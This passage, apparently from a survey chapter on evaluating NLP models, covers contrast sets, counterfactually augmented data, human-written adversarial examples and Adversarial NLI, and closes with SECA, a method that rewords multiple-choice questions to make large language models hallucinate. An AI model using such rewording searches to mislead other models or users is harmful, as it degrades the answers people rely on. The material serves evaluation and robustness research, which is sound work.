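The experts listed the skills that a dataset is supposed to test, then wrote edits for each skill. For DROP, a reading test whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic, they added a step of reasoning to some questions, reversed the meaning of others (by changing "shortest" to "longest", for instance), and altered the order of events. For a test of sentence structure, an editor changed "The clerics demanded talks with local US commanders" to "The clerics demanded talks with great urgency", so that the phrase beginning "with" describes the demanding instead of the talks. Most edits took one to three minutes, but edits to sentence structure took 10 to 15.

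The editors did not look at a model's answers while they worked. Gardner and colleagues argue that doing so would bias the test towards that model's weaknesses, though they accept trying out a few edits on a model beforehand to see which skills deserve attention. For a similar reason, they would like new datasets to come with contrast sets from the start, before anyone has built models for the data.

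### One score for the whole set

A model's consistency is the share of contrast sets in which it answers every item correctly, including the original. One set from a test about the order of events shows why consistency differs from accuracy. The question is which happened first, Colonel Collins's selection as an astronaut or her "normal progression". The table gives the answers of two crude rules, one that assumes events happened in the order the text mentions them and one that always answers that the selection came first.

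| Sentence | Correct answer | Order of mention | Always "selection" |
|---|---|---|---|
| She followed a normal progression once she was picked | Selection | Progression (wrong) | Selection (right) |
| Once she was picked, she followed a normal progression | Selection | Selection (right) | Selection (right) |
| She followed a normal progression before she was picked | Progression | Progression (right) | Selection (wrong) |

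Each rule gets two of the three sentences right (67% accuracy) without using the words "once" and "before", but both have a consistency of zero on this set. The second sentence keeps the original's label, so a contrast set can also include label-preserving edits. The order-of-mention rule gives different answers for the first two sentences, although the correct answer is the same for both.

Adding another edit to a set can lower a model's consistency score but never raise it, so the score on a few edits is an upper limit on its score over the whole region around the original. Failing a set shows that the model is wrong somewhere in that region, but a model that passes may still be wrong on nearby inputs that weren't tested. Scores on sets of different sizes aren't comparable, since a model has more chances to fail a set of six than a pair.

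### What the first contrast sets found

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets and tested a leading model of the time on each. For four datasets, they also tested themselves on at least 100 original items and one edited version of each, and nobody answered items they had written. Results for six of the ten datasets follow. The scores are percentages, but the measure differs from row to row.

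| Task | Model, original | Model, edited | Model, consistency | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
| For or against a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Who a passage refers to (Quoref) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| Applying causes and effects | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| Number questions (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 | not tested | not tested |
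| Sentence structure | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | not tested | not tested |

Human scores help show whether a model's score fell because the model is weak or because the edited test is harder. People did almost equally well on the original and edited film reviews, so BERT's loss of 9.6 points is hard to attribute to a harder test. On Quoref, people lost 6.8 points and the model lost 15.1, which suggests that the edited questions were harder for both.

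Of the ten datasets, DROP had the largest fall in model performance, from an F1 of 79.9 to 54.2. It had no human comparison, but most of the fall probably reflects a real weakness in the model rather than harder questions. In a sample of 100 edits, the model did best on those that added a reasoning step, which should make a question harder. Its F1 was 67.5 on those edits, 53.2 on edits that reversed meanings, and 47.3 on edits that reordered events. Reordering events shouldn't make a question much harder for a reader.

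Nearly all of BERT's errors on the edited film reviews were obstinate errors, meaning that it kept its answer when the correct one changed. BERT was wrong about 6.2% of the originals and 15.8% of the edited versions, and it failed 22.2% of the pairs. The first two figures add up to almost exactly the third, so BERT was hardly ever wrong about both versions of a review. When there are two labels and the edit reverses the correct one, a model that is wrong about only one version must have given both the same label. In about 16% of pairs, then, BERT classified the original correctly and gave the edited version the same label, which a human label confirms was wrong.

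In the sentence-structure test, a parser choosing at random between the two likely readings would get both versions right 25% of the time, but the tested parser did so only 17.3% of the time. Its reading seems to have depended on the words before the edited phrase, such as "demanded talks with", and not on what followed.

### Newer models on the same kind of test

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, tested two newer models on the DROP contrast sets. OpenAI's o3-mini had a consistency of 53.5%, compared with 39.0% for the 2020 model and 35.5% for Meta's Llama 3.3. The comparison favors the 2020 model because it was trained on DROP's own questions.

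They also used CondaQA, which asks the same question about a passage containing a negation and three edited versions of it. The edits paraphrase the negation, change what it applies to, or remove it. People answered all four versions correctly 81.6% of the time, against 48.5% for Llama 3.3 and 45.9% for o3-mini. The models were given all four versions in one conversation. When each version had its own conversation, Llama's score dropped to 36.2% and o3-mini's to 40.3%. Presenting the versions together apparently draws attention to what has changed, a hint that a model wouldn't get in ordinary use.

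Both models date from around the start of 2025, and current ones are far more capable. In a test from September 2026, *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (Yadav and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a perfect score for a leading language model on 163 pairs of sentences in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. Many of the pairs contrast an insult with a condemnation of it, as in "She was called [slur]" and "Calling a woman [slur] is wrong." The best of five simple classifiers got both sentences right in 82% of those pairs. The perfect score is weak evidence about contrast sets in general, because a program built all the sentences from a few dozen templates, and Yadav and Bhardwaj call the language model an "author-model ceiling", which suggests that it helped write the test.

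Writing edits by hand is slow, so researchers have begun to use language models for that too. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, for example, prompts a model to rewrite a multiple-choice question so that a different option becomes correct. Gill and colleagues compared edits by GPT-4 Turbo with the human edits in DROP and CondaQA. Researchers who compared the two often preferred the generated edits, but these were usually easier to answer, so an edit with the right label can still make a poor test. On questions with an added step, GPT-4o's consistency was 60% for the generated edits and 34% for the human ones, though with only about 50 pairs of each.

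The same study casts some doubt on expert judgement. The researchers who rated the edits judged valid only 84% of the human-written DROP edits and 61% of the CondaQA edits that changed what a negation applied to. The samples were small, about 30 edits of each kind, and the raters judged whether an edit followed the guidelines, not whether its label was correct.

### "Almost the methodological opposite"

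Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. In their account, an adversarial edit changes the model's decision but not the correct label, whereas experts write the edits in a contrast set to change the correct label, without regard to any particular model.

This combines two differences that don't have to go together, as methods from earlier sections show:

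| Method | Correct label | Does a model guide the choice of edits? |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's synonym swaps | Meant to stay the same | Yes |
| AddOneSent's distractor sentences | Stays the same | No |
| The antonym attack | Meant to change | Yes |
| Contrast sets | Usually changes | No |

Whether the label changes is the less important of the two. The formal definition of a contrast set allows any text close to the original, paired with its correct label, and one of the sentences about Colonel Collins keeps the original's label. Strictly speaking, a collection of valid adversarial examples close to an original would also fit the definition, though it would be a very unrepresentative sample of the texts around that original.

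Whether a model guides the search for edits matters more, because it determines what the score means. An attack such as the antonym attack keeps the edits on which one model fails, so its success rate depends on how many edits it tried and is weak evidence about other models. A contrast set uses the same edits for every model. BERT made obstinate errors on about 16% of the film reviews, each of which had a single edit that nobody had chosen for its effect on BERT.

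A third difference is that an adversarial example demonstrates one error, while a contrast set is supposed to show whether the model's boundary is in the right place. The two scores are more alike than this suggests. If A is a model's accuracy on the originals and s is the share of correctly handled originals for which at least one edit in the set causes an error, then

consistency = A(1 − s).

Here s is the success rate of an attack limited to the expert's edits. For the film reviews, A is 0.938 and s is about 0.17, which gives 0.78. A contrast set therefore tests the boundary only where the expert's edits cover it. Its advantage is that the expert chose those edits to represent the task, so the share a model gets wrong shows more than that errors exist.

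### Reviews rewritten to reverse their verdict

The 488 film reviews in the IMDb test came from an earlier study that used such edits mainly for training. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid online workers to rewrite about 2,500 reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping each review coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. Researchers call the combined set of original and rewritten texts counterfactually augmented data.

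The workers found many ways to reverse a review's verdict. Some replaced adjectives or changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put quotation marks around "realistic" to make it sarcastic, or turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic". They were asked for the smallest necessary change, but this evidently left them plenty of choice. When Kaushik and colleagues compared the places where two workers had changed the same review, the overlap averaged about 26%.

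The third instruction, against unnecessary changes, makes the data useful for training. Suppose that 100 reviews contain the word "horror" and 70 of them are negative. A model trained on them will learn to associate "horror" with negative reviews. If workers edit each review to reverse its verdict but keep the word, the collection gains 70 positive and 30 negative reviews containing "horror". That brings the totals to 100 of each, so the word no longer predicts the verdict. This works even if nobody has identified "horror" as a misleading clue beforehand.

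Kaushik and colleagues trained several kinds of classifier on original reviews, rewritten ones, or both. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word:

| Training data | Linear, original reviews | Linear, rewritten | BERT, original reviews | BERT, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0% | 51.0% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 rewritten | 58.3% | 91.2% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
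| 1,700 of each | 83.7% | 87.3% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 original | 85.1% | 54.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The linear model's 51.0% on the rewritten reviews is close to chance, but it correctly changed its prediction in at least 31% of the pairs. It was right about 80% of the originals, so it would have scored about 20% on the rewritten reviews if it had kept every prediction. Training on both kinds of review raised the score to 87.3%, but lowered accuracy on original reviews by 1.4 points compared with training on the same number of reviews, all originals. BERT, which had already learned from a great deal of other text, had much less to gain.

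The models trained on rewritten reviews may also have learned the workers' habits. A linear model scored higher on rewritten reviews than any model in the table did on the originals, which suggests the workers relied on obvious words such as "great" and "worst". BERT could tell rewritten reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. The experts' edits to the same reviews seem to have been harder for BERT. After training on 19,000 original reviews, it scored 88.3% on the workers' edits and, apparently in the same set-up, 84.2% on the experts' edits.

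Better evidence comes from texts that no worker had edited. BERT trained on both original and edited film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews alone. It also gained about four points on tweets and four on Yelp reviews. Most of the other models improved as well.

For natural language inference, the workers rewrote one sentence of each SNLI pair to fit each of the two other possible labels, and left the other sentence unchanged. BERT trained on half a million original pairs scored 90.4% on original pairs but only 54.3% when the first sentence had changed. A model given only the second sentence of each pair scored 69.0% on original pairs, because the SNLI writers' habits often reveal the label. On pairs with a new first sentence it scored 15.4%, below the 33% or so expected from guessing, because its input didn't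 include the edit and it kept giving the old answer.

### Why rewritten data can fail to help

Later attempts to train on such data had mixed results. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, argue that the process that removes misleading clues can also remove useful ones.

A picture caption describes a lady with two children who are eating a pizza. The sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from the caption. A worker can turn that sentence into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If every worker changes the verb, the number words stay the same in both versions of each pair, just as "horror" did in the film reviews. The pairs then don't train the model to use numbers, although numbers matter to the correct label.

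Joshi and He make this precise with a simple model. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let a useful feature have an average value of yμ, so that it points in the direction of the label. An ideal edit reverses both the label and the feature, and the feature still points in the direction of the new label. If the edit leaves the feature alone, the original has label y and average yμ, while the edited copy has label −y and the same average yμ. Averaged over both, the relation between feature and label is

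½(μ − μ) = 0,

and a linear model trained on the data gives the feature no weight. The same calculation applies to misleading features, which is why the method works when the edits change every useful feature and nothing else.

Training on counterfactual data can increase a model's error when the edits change only some of the useful features. Joshi and He prove that this happens if the edited features account for less than about 77% of the total strength of the useful ones, under simplified assumptions that give useful and misleading features equal strength. The exact figure depends on those assumptions, but it suggests that the edits have to cover a large share of the useful features.

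They then tested the idea on the sentence pairs from Kaushik and colleagues, sorted by type of edit. Each training set contained 1,400 pairs, half of them original and half edited, and the comparison set contained 1,400 ordinary SNLI pairs. The accuracy of RoBERTa was:

| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: changed negation | Test: changed numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
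| Ordinary pairs | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% | 74.4% |
| Replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% | 69.9% |
| Inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% | 66.3% |

Training on one type of edit improved results on that type but worsened them on the other three. Training on a broader type, which replaced whole phrases, gave better results than training on ordinary pairs for replaced and inserted words, but worse results for negation and numbers. Using more types of edit in a training set of the same size improved accuracy on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from more varied sources.

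More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. On MNLI, edited pairs were better than ordinary ones only up to about 2,000 training examples. They also helped stronger models less. BERT scored 60.2% with edited data and 59.7% without it, but RoBERTa scored 70.0% with it and 73.8% without.

The workers' edits even strengthened one misleading clue, the association between negation words and contradiction. Adding "not" is an easy way to write a contradiction, and negation words were already more common in SNLI's contradictions. On MNLI pairs in which the second sentence contains a negation but doesn't contradict the first, accuracy was 55.7% after training on edited data and 63.3% after training on ordinary pairs.

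Joshi and He tested inference and question answering, not sentiment, so their findings don't overturn the gains on product reviews. Their argument may also explain why the tasks differ. Reversing a long review coherently means changing most of its judgements, so the edits cover many useful features at once, whereas changing one word is often enough to reverse the label of a short sentence pair.

### When the same search produces an explanation

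"Counterfactual" has a related use in research on explaining automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input that would have changed the model's decision. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, quote an example about a bank loan: "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan." A program can find such a change by searching for the input x′ that minimises

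d(x, x′) + λ·d′(f(x′), y*),

where y* is the desired decision, d′ measures how far the model's output is from it, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The same search produces adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues, who introduced these explanations, accordingly called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name".

Browne and Swift accept that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent, but argue that they differ in the inputs they change. A change of income means something to a loan applicant, whereas changes to individual pixels usually don't mean anything to a viewer. This distinction works less well for text, where a single change can be both meaningful and adversarial. TextFooler's swap of "contrived situations" for "engineered circumstances" is intelligible, yet it changed a classifier's label for a negative review to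 positive.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, argues that the two differ mainly in whether the new prediction is correct. If a classifier never made a mistake, a search could still find the smallest change to an image that moves its prediction from "3" to "9", and this would be a sound explanation of how the classifier separates the two digits. No adversarial example could exist, because the classifier would be right about the new image too. The two concepts therefore can't be the same, even if one program searches for both. Browne and Swift could reply that they only claimed the searches were equivalent, and Freiesleben agrees that the usual search never checks whether the new prediction is wrong. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial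 Examples*, also identify conditions under which popular methods for finding each are equivalent, but their result doesn't address whether the new prediction is correct.

The table uses the film-review sentence from the first section to show which cases fit each definition. In each row, the model correctly classified the original as positive, and we assume that no smaller edit would have changed its prediction.

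| Edit to "best" | New prediction | Reverses the correct label? | Counterfactual explanation? | Adversarial, for Freiesleben? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "top" | Negative | No | Yes | Yes |
| "worst" | Negative | Yes | Yes | No |
| "worst" | Positive | Yes | No | No |

Attack programs mistakenly record the case in the second row as a success. Without a check on the correct label, these programs are searching for counterfactual explanations, some of which are adversarial. The last row is an obstinate error, which a contrast set would catch. Freiesleben's definition excludes such errors because the definition requires the prediction to change.

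Freiesleben's second, less important difference is that an adversarial example only has to be close to the original, while a counterfactual explanation has to be as close as possible. Suppose a higher income alone would have got a woman the loan. An explanation that changed both her income and her gender would wrongly suggest that her gender had counted against her. The instruction to avoid unnecessary changes protected the rewritten film reviews in much the same way, since a worker who replaced "horror" along with the verdict would have preserved the false connection between the genre and the verdict.

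We can judge whether the new prediction is correct only if there is a correct answer, and some decisions may not have one. In Freiesleben's example of an adversarial loan application, a woman claims to own two more pets than she does and gets the loan as a result. Her finances haven't changed, so the new decision looks like a mistake if the old one was right. But Browne and Swift point out that when a bank uses a model to decide who gets credit, there is no independent fact for the decision to match. Film reviews are easier to judge, because readers can say whether the reviewer's verdict has changed.

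## Adversarial inputs written or found by people

Experts write contrast sets without looking at a model's answers. Other researchers give writers a model to fool, so people do by hand the search that TextFooler and similar programs automate. A person who understands the text should be able to avoid word swaps that change its meaning. If people can't find valid swaps either, there may be few to find.

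### Word swaps made by hand

Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, asked 43 online workers to fool a RoBERTa classifier that labelled 93.8% of film reviews correctly. The workers first practised on three easier tasks, and in the last one they could replace words in a review however they liked. In the main task, they had to preserve the review's meaning and grammar, and could replace words but not add or delete any. The screen highlighted the words that most affected the prediction and showed the classifier's new prediction after each round of changes. Workers had to complete at least 15 rounds per review.

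The workers changed the prediction for 86% of the reviews without the rules and 48.8% with them. They had more practice by the time they worked under the rules, so the rules probably caused most of the drop.

Four programs then attacked the same 170 reviews. One of them, SememePSO, uses a dictionary that breaks word meanings into small units. A separate group of people rated the sentiment and naturalness of each version. A version counted as keeping its label if its average sentiment rating fell on the same side of the midpoint as the original label. The third column of figures is the product of the first two, and is approximate because the researchers left out texts rated exactly at the midpoint.

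| Attack | Changed the prediction | Successes that kept the label | Both, as a share of reviews | Average queries per valid success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 28% | 10.9 |
| Genetic algorithm | 38.2% | 86% | 33% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 92% | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 35% | 293 |
| SememePSO | 100% | 82% | 82% | 140,956 |

People kept the label least often, even though they were the only attackers who could read the reviews. They may have paid more attention to the changing prediction on the screen than to the instruction to preserve the meaning. The length of the reviews also helped the programs. TextFooler reversed a phrase by changing "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", but people who read the whole review still gave it the most negative rating possible.

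Among the versions that kept their label, the successful human ones did not differ significantly in naturalness from those of any program. This comparison included fewer than 50 human versions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

### Rare, or just hard to find?

The 10.9 queries suggest that people search far more efficiently than programs, but this count excludes the queries used to highlight influential words. Highlighting takes one query per word, or about 200 for a 200-word review. BAE's 293 queries presumably include a similar ranking of the words, so its disadvantage may be small. SememePSO's 140,956 queries are still far more than people needed, even with highlighting included. People were slow, however, and spent an average of 111 minutes on the main task.

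*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) examined the word swaps that people chose. On a logarithmic average, the original word was about 1.8 times as common in the classifier's training data as its human replacement, compared with 4.5 to 12 times for the programs' replacements. People therefore relied less on unfamiliar words, which Hauser and colleagues had identified as part of TextFooler's success. Measured by word vectors, the human replacements were also closer in meaning to the original words than those of every program except the genetic algorithm.

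TextFooler found swaps that fool the classifier and keep the correct label for about nine in ten long reviews, so such swaps are evidently common. It is less clear how many swaps also preserve the meaning, because nobody compared the meaning of the original and altered reviews. The human results suggest that these are fairly scarce. People could use any word they knew, with no similarity threshold to exclude good synonyms, but they fooled the classifier while keeping the correct label for only 28% of the reviews. Their successful swaps were also less similar to the original words than their unsuccessful ones (an average cosine distance of 0.52, against 0.44), so close synonyms often weren't enough.

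More attempts might have helped, but perhaps not much, because each round's effect on the classifier's confidence dropped sharply after the sixth. Experienced language researchers had an even lower success rate than the online workers, who may have applied the rules less strictly.

### Writing from scratch against a model

A writer who doesn't have to start from an existing text has many more options. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built a large collection of examples written this way for natural language inference, *Adversarial NLI*. They gave each online worker a short passage and one of the three labels, and asked for a sentence that fit the label but that a model would label differently. The worker saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round of collection, or ten in later rounds.

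When the model's answer differed from the writer's intended label, two other people labelled the pair. If both agreed with the writer, the pair counted as a confirmed error. If they disagreed with each other, a third person broke the tie. One passage contrasts melee weapons, used in hand-to-hand combat, with ranged weapons. The writer wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" as a contradiction, but the model predicted that it followed from the passage. Two of the three checkers chose "contradiction" and the other chose "neutral".

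After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process. The first model was BERT, and the later ones were groups of RoBERTa models. The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text to the Wikipedia passages used before.

| Round | Training items | Test items | Model disagreed with the writer | Confirmed errors | Share of disagreements confirmed |
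|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,946 | 1,000 | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62% |
| 2 | 45,460 | 1,000 | 16.6% | 8.1% | 49% |
| 3 | 100,459 | 1,200 | 17.5% | 8.6% | 49% |

The test sets contain only confirmed errors, while the training sets also include sentences that the model labelled correctly. Writers needed an average of 3.4 attempts per passage in the first round and 6.4 in the later ones. The rate of confirmed errors on Wikipedia passages alone fell again in the third round, to 6.9%.

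The collection was very hard for the models of the time. Guessing gives about 33%, and the accuracy of models trained on data from all three rounds was:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (2026) | 70.4% | 57.2% | 55.3% |

The last row comes from *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026), in which Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues trained a small recent language model on the same collection but with a different mixture of other data.

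RoBERTa seems to have made little use of the passages in the later rounds. A version trained and tested only on the workers' sentences scored 46.3% and 42.8%, within three points of the version that was also given the passages. The workers' wording evidently still revealed some of the labels.

Large language models also did badly on this test at first. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that models smaller than GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and that GPT-3 showed only "signs of life" on the third round. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that even the largest Llama 3.1 model, before any training to follow instructions, scored below 70% on that round. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, November 2026) reported third-round scores for six open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Their F1 scores, averaged over the three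 labels, ranged from 45.5 to 61.5 without examples in the prompt, and the best score with examples was 66.8. Today's strongest models would probably do better, but developers rarely report results on this kind of test.

### Validity without an original

None of these sentences is an altered version of a correctly handled text, so there is no earlier wording to stay close to and no earlier meaning to preserve. The only condition left is that the prediction differs from the correct label, O(x):

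f(x) ≠ O(x).

An adversarial input that a person writes from scratch fits the broad definition Gilmer and colleagues adopted. The terms "fickle" and "obstinate" don't apply, because there is no second text to compare it with. A writer could still try to avoid suspicion, but Nie and colleagues had no reason to require that.

By this standard, an adversarial input is an error that someone went looking for. A single one is therefore weak evidence about a model, since every imperfect model makes errors. The effort needed to find one is more informative, so the number of attempts matters.

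Validity now depends entirely on the people who check the label. *VAULT* (2025) describes a similar process without people, in which one language model writes the sentences and three others must agree on the label. This is much cheaper, but a wrong label can pass if all three models make the same mistake.

### Three meanings of "natural"

Researchers sometimes call inputs like these "natural adversarial examples", but the phrase has several meanings. In *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks and colleagues used it for photographs that a standard image classifier got wrong, with "natural" meaning that nobody had altered them.

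*Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* (Zhao, Dua and Singh, 2018) had used the same phrase for inputs that a program generates. The program represents an original input as a vector, looks for nearby vectors, and turns them into new images or sentences. "Natural" here means that the output looks realistic or reads fluently. Each output is still derived from an original input, so its correct label may differ from the original's.

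Other researchers ask people to write the inputs, as Nie and colleagues did for Adversarial NLI. They mention an earlier project by Wallace and colleagues, in which trivia experts wrote questions to defeat question-answering programs. Such text is natural in that a person wrote it, but it may be quite unlike what people write when they aren't trying to fool a model. Adversarial NLI therefore shows that people can find errors, but it doesn't measure how often users would run into them.

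### Choosing items because one model failed

Hendrycks's photographs and Nie's test sentences have something else in common, which is that a particular model's failure decided what went into the test. Suppose a test contains only items that model A gets wrong. The accuracy of another model B is then

1 − P(B is wrong | A is wrong),

so B's score depends on how far its errors overlap with A's. A weaker model with different weaknesses can outscore a stronger one that resembles A.

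In Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa did worse relative to other models on the rounds built from its own errors. Before training on the second round's data, the RoBERTa models used to collect that round scored 19.3% on its test set, while a BERT model at the same stage scored 32.6%. In the third round, the figures were 20.4% and 33.4%. Yet RoBERTa beat BERT on both ordinary test sets. The effect remained after training on all three rounds. RoBERTa beat BERT by 16 points on the first round, which consists of BERT's errors, but by less than a point on the two rounds that consist of RoBERTa's errors. XLNet and the 2026 model show a similar pattern, with both scoring below RoBERTa on the first round and above it on the others.

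Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem on a larger scale by filtering existing tests. Their method trains many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations, removes the items that most of the classifiers get right, and repeats. It resembles Hendrycks and colleagues' work with photographs in that nobody edits the remaining items. Phang and colleagues filtered four tests with each of 18 models. The models' ranking changed depending on which model was used for filtering, and nearly every model fell several places when it was the one used.

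They also found that stronger filters left items on which the original annotators had agreed less, and simple arithmetic suggests why. Suppose 2% of a test's labels are wrong, and a model contradicts all of those along with 8% of the correct ones. Among the items it "fails", the share with wrong labels is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.08) = 20%.

If a better model contradicts only 2% of the correct labels, the share of its apparent failures that are faults in the test rises to 51%. This share grows as models improve. The collection of Adversarial NLI fits this pattern, since checkers confirmed 62% of the disagreements with BERT but 49% after RoBERTa replaced it.

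Contested labels can still lower the scores of recent models. *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol on ordinary sentence pairs that 100 people had labelled. The model's accuracy was 71% on pairs that met the loosest requirement for agreement among those people and 98% on pairs that met the strictest.

### The case for collecting failures

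Nie and colleagues guard against bad labels mainly with a human check, which Phang and colleagues' filters lacked. The check seems to have worked fairly well, since an expert who annotated 500 items from each round found that only 3% to 4% were ambiguous or had a debatable label. The expert may have been more lenient than a large group of readers, and the pair about melee weapons shows that a contested item could pass. Still, ambiguity on that scale can't explain scores below 50%.

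Nie and colleagues have a weaker answer to the objection that the test depends on one model. In the second and third rounds, each attempt faced a RoBERTa model picked at random from a group, to stop writers from exploiting one model's quirks. The group still scored well below chance on the resulting test sets, which they take as evidence that the errors are common to that class of model. But the models in the group differed only in their random seeds, so the result shows that RoBERTa models share weaknesses with one another. BERT's scores of about 33% suggest that other models share those weaknesses only in part. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that the three kinds of model have different weaknesses, and say that a more varied group could easily replace the RoBERTa models.

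Training on the collection gives better evidence that it captures something general. Adding it to RoBERTa's training data raised accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, and on antonyms from 81.6% to 85.9%, but there was almost no gain on negation. Phang and colleagues cite other work in which training on adversarially collected data helped with other adversarial tests but hurt performance on unrelated kinds of text, though collecting over many rounds gave better results.

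The remaining argument is that ordinary tests soon become too easy, while writers can always start a new round against the latest model. Phang and colleagues don't dispute this. They found that Adversarial NLI was harder for every model they tried, and that stronger models still tended to do better on it. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model its writers were trying to fool. For Adversarial NLI, that means disregarding BERT's score on the first round and RoBERTa's on the other two.

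## Rephrased questions put to large language models

The first section described a complete rewrite of a film review that kept the verdict but was too far from the original by every distance measure. Researchers now use rewrites of this kind to attack large language models. One language model rewords a question, a second checks whether the meaning has stayed the same, and a third answers the new version. The validity of the result depends mostly on the second model.

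### Equivalence as a yes-or-no constraint

Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SECA*, look for rewordings that make a model hallucinate, that is, give a false or unsupported answer as if it were true. They start from the definition used for images but replace distance with a requirement that the original and reworded questions be equivalent. They reject similarity as the replacement because "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" is very similar to the same question with 3p, yet the answers differ.

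Let x₀ be the original multiple-choice question, y* a wrong option picked in advance, and P(y* | x) the probability that the model under attack chooses that option when asked x. The problem is to

maximise log P(y* | x), subject to SE(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ X.

SE is 1 if the checker model classifies the two questions as equivalent and 0 otherwise. X is the set of texts the rewording model produces. Liang and colleagues treat all of them as coherent because such models normally produce coherent English.

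The checker has to confirm that the original and rephrased questions entail each other, and that the new one adds no information beyond the original and its answer options, omits nothing essential, keeps the meaning and has the same correct answer. These conditions require both meaning preservation and label invariance. Entailment is normally a relation between statements, because they can be true or false and questions can't. Under one common extension, a question entails another if every full answer to the first also answers the second, but the instructions leave the checker to work out what entailment between questions means.

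The search keeps the rewordings that make the wrong option more likely and that the checker accepts, then rewords them again. The checker compares every version with the original question, so small changes can't add up unnoticed as they could in TextFooler's released program.

The paper's main example is clearly valid. "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" has the same meaning as the original question. The model correctly answered 12 to the original but chose 8 for the rephrased version, after arithmetic that made no sense.

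Liang and colleagues tested the attack on 347 questions from MMLU, the general-knowledge test, choosing only questions on which all seven of their main target models favoured the right option. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and GPT-4.1 judged its explanation to be false or unfaithful to the question. They also ran a smaller test on GPT-4 with about 100 of the questions. The table averages their success rates over 16 subjects:

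| Model | Original, one try | Reworded, one try | Original, any of 30 tries | Reworded, any of 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.6% | 28.8% | 55.8% | 82.6% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.1% | 18.1% | 1.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4 | 1.1% | 28.5% | 5.9% | 33.6% |

The paper emphasises the results for 30 tries, which make Llama look unreliable even on the original questions. The rewordings still made a large difference on a single try, which is closer to what a user would experience.

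GPT-4 failed almost as often in one try as in thirty, so it must have answered most of the reworded questions wrong either nearly every time or hardly ever. A rewording that reliably misleads the model would cause repeated failures, but so would one that changed the correct answer.

### What the checker let through

According to the paper, SECA had an equivalence error of 0.00 in the main comparison. This result was guaranteed because the same checker had already removed every question it classified as different before it scored the final questions.

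A comparison with two human annotators is more informative. Of the pairs that the checker called equivalent, one annotator agreed on 77.4% and the other on 67.7%. Neither accepted a pair that the checker had rejected. Liang and colleagues don't report the number of pairs, but all their percentages fit a sample of 52, with the checker approving 31, the first annotator 24 and the second 21. Agreement over all the pairs is reasonably strong, as they say, but an attack uses only the approved pairs, and the annotators thought that about 23% and 32% of those, respectively, had changed the question.

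Some of these faulty rewordings would not have counted as successes, because GPT-4.1 judged each explanation against the reworded question without seeing the original. If the rewording had plainly made the "wrong" option right, GPT-4.1 should have found nothing wrong with the explanation. A rewording that only made the question vaguer would be more likely to count as a success.

A series of rewordings in the paper shows how this can happen. It begins with "What is the wild progenitor of maize?" and ends with "Which historical plant is acknowledged as the ancestor of modern maize?" The word "wild" disappears after the third version. "Historical" is slightly misleading, because the wild ancestor of maize, a grass called teosinte, still grows in Mexico. The correct answer probably stays the same, but the last question gives less help in finding it.

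### Questions about a supplied passage

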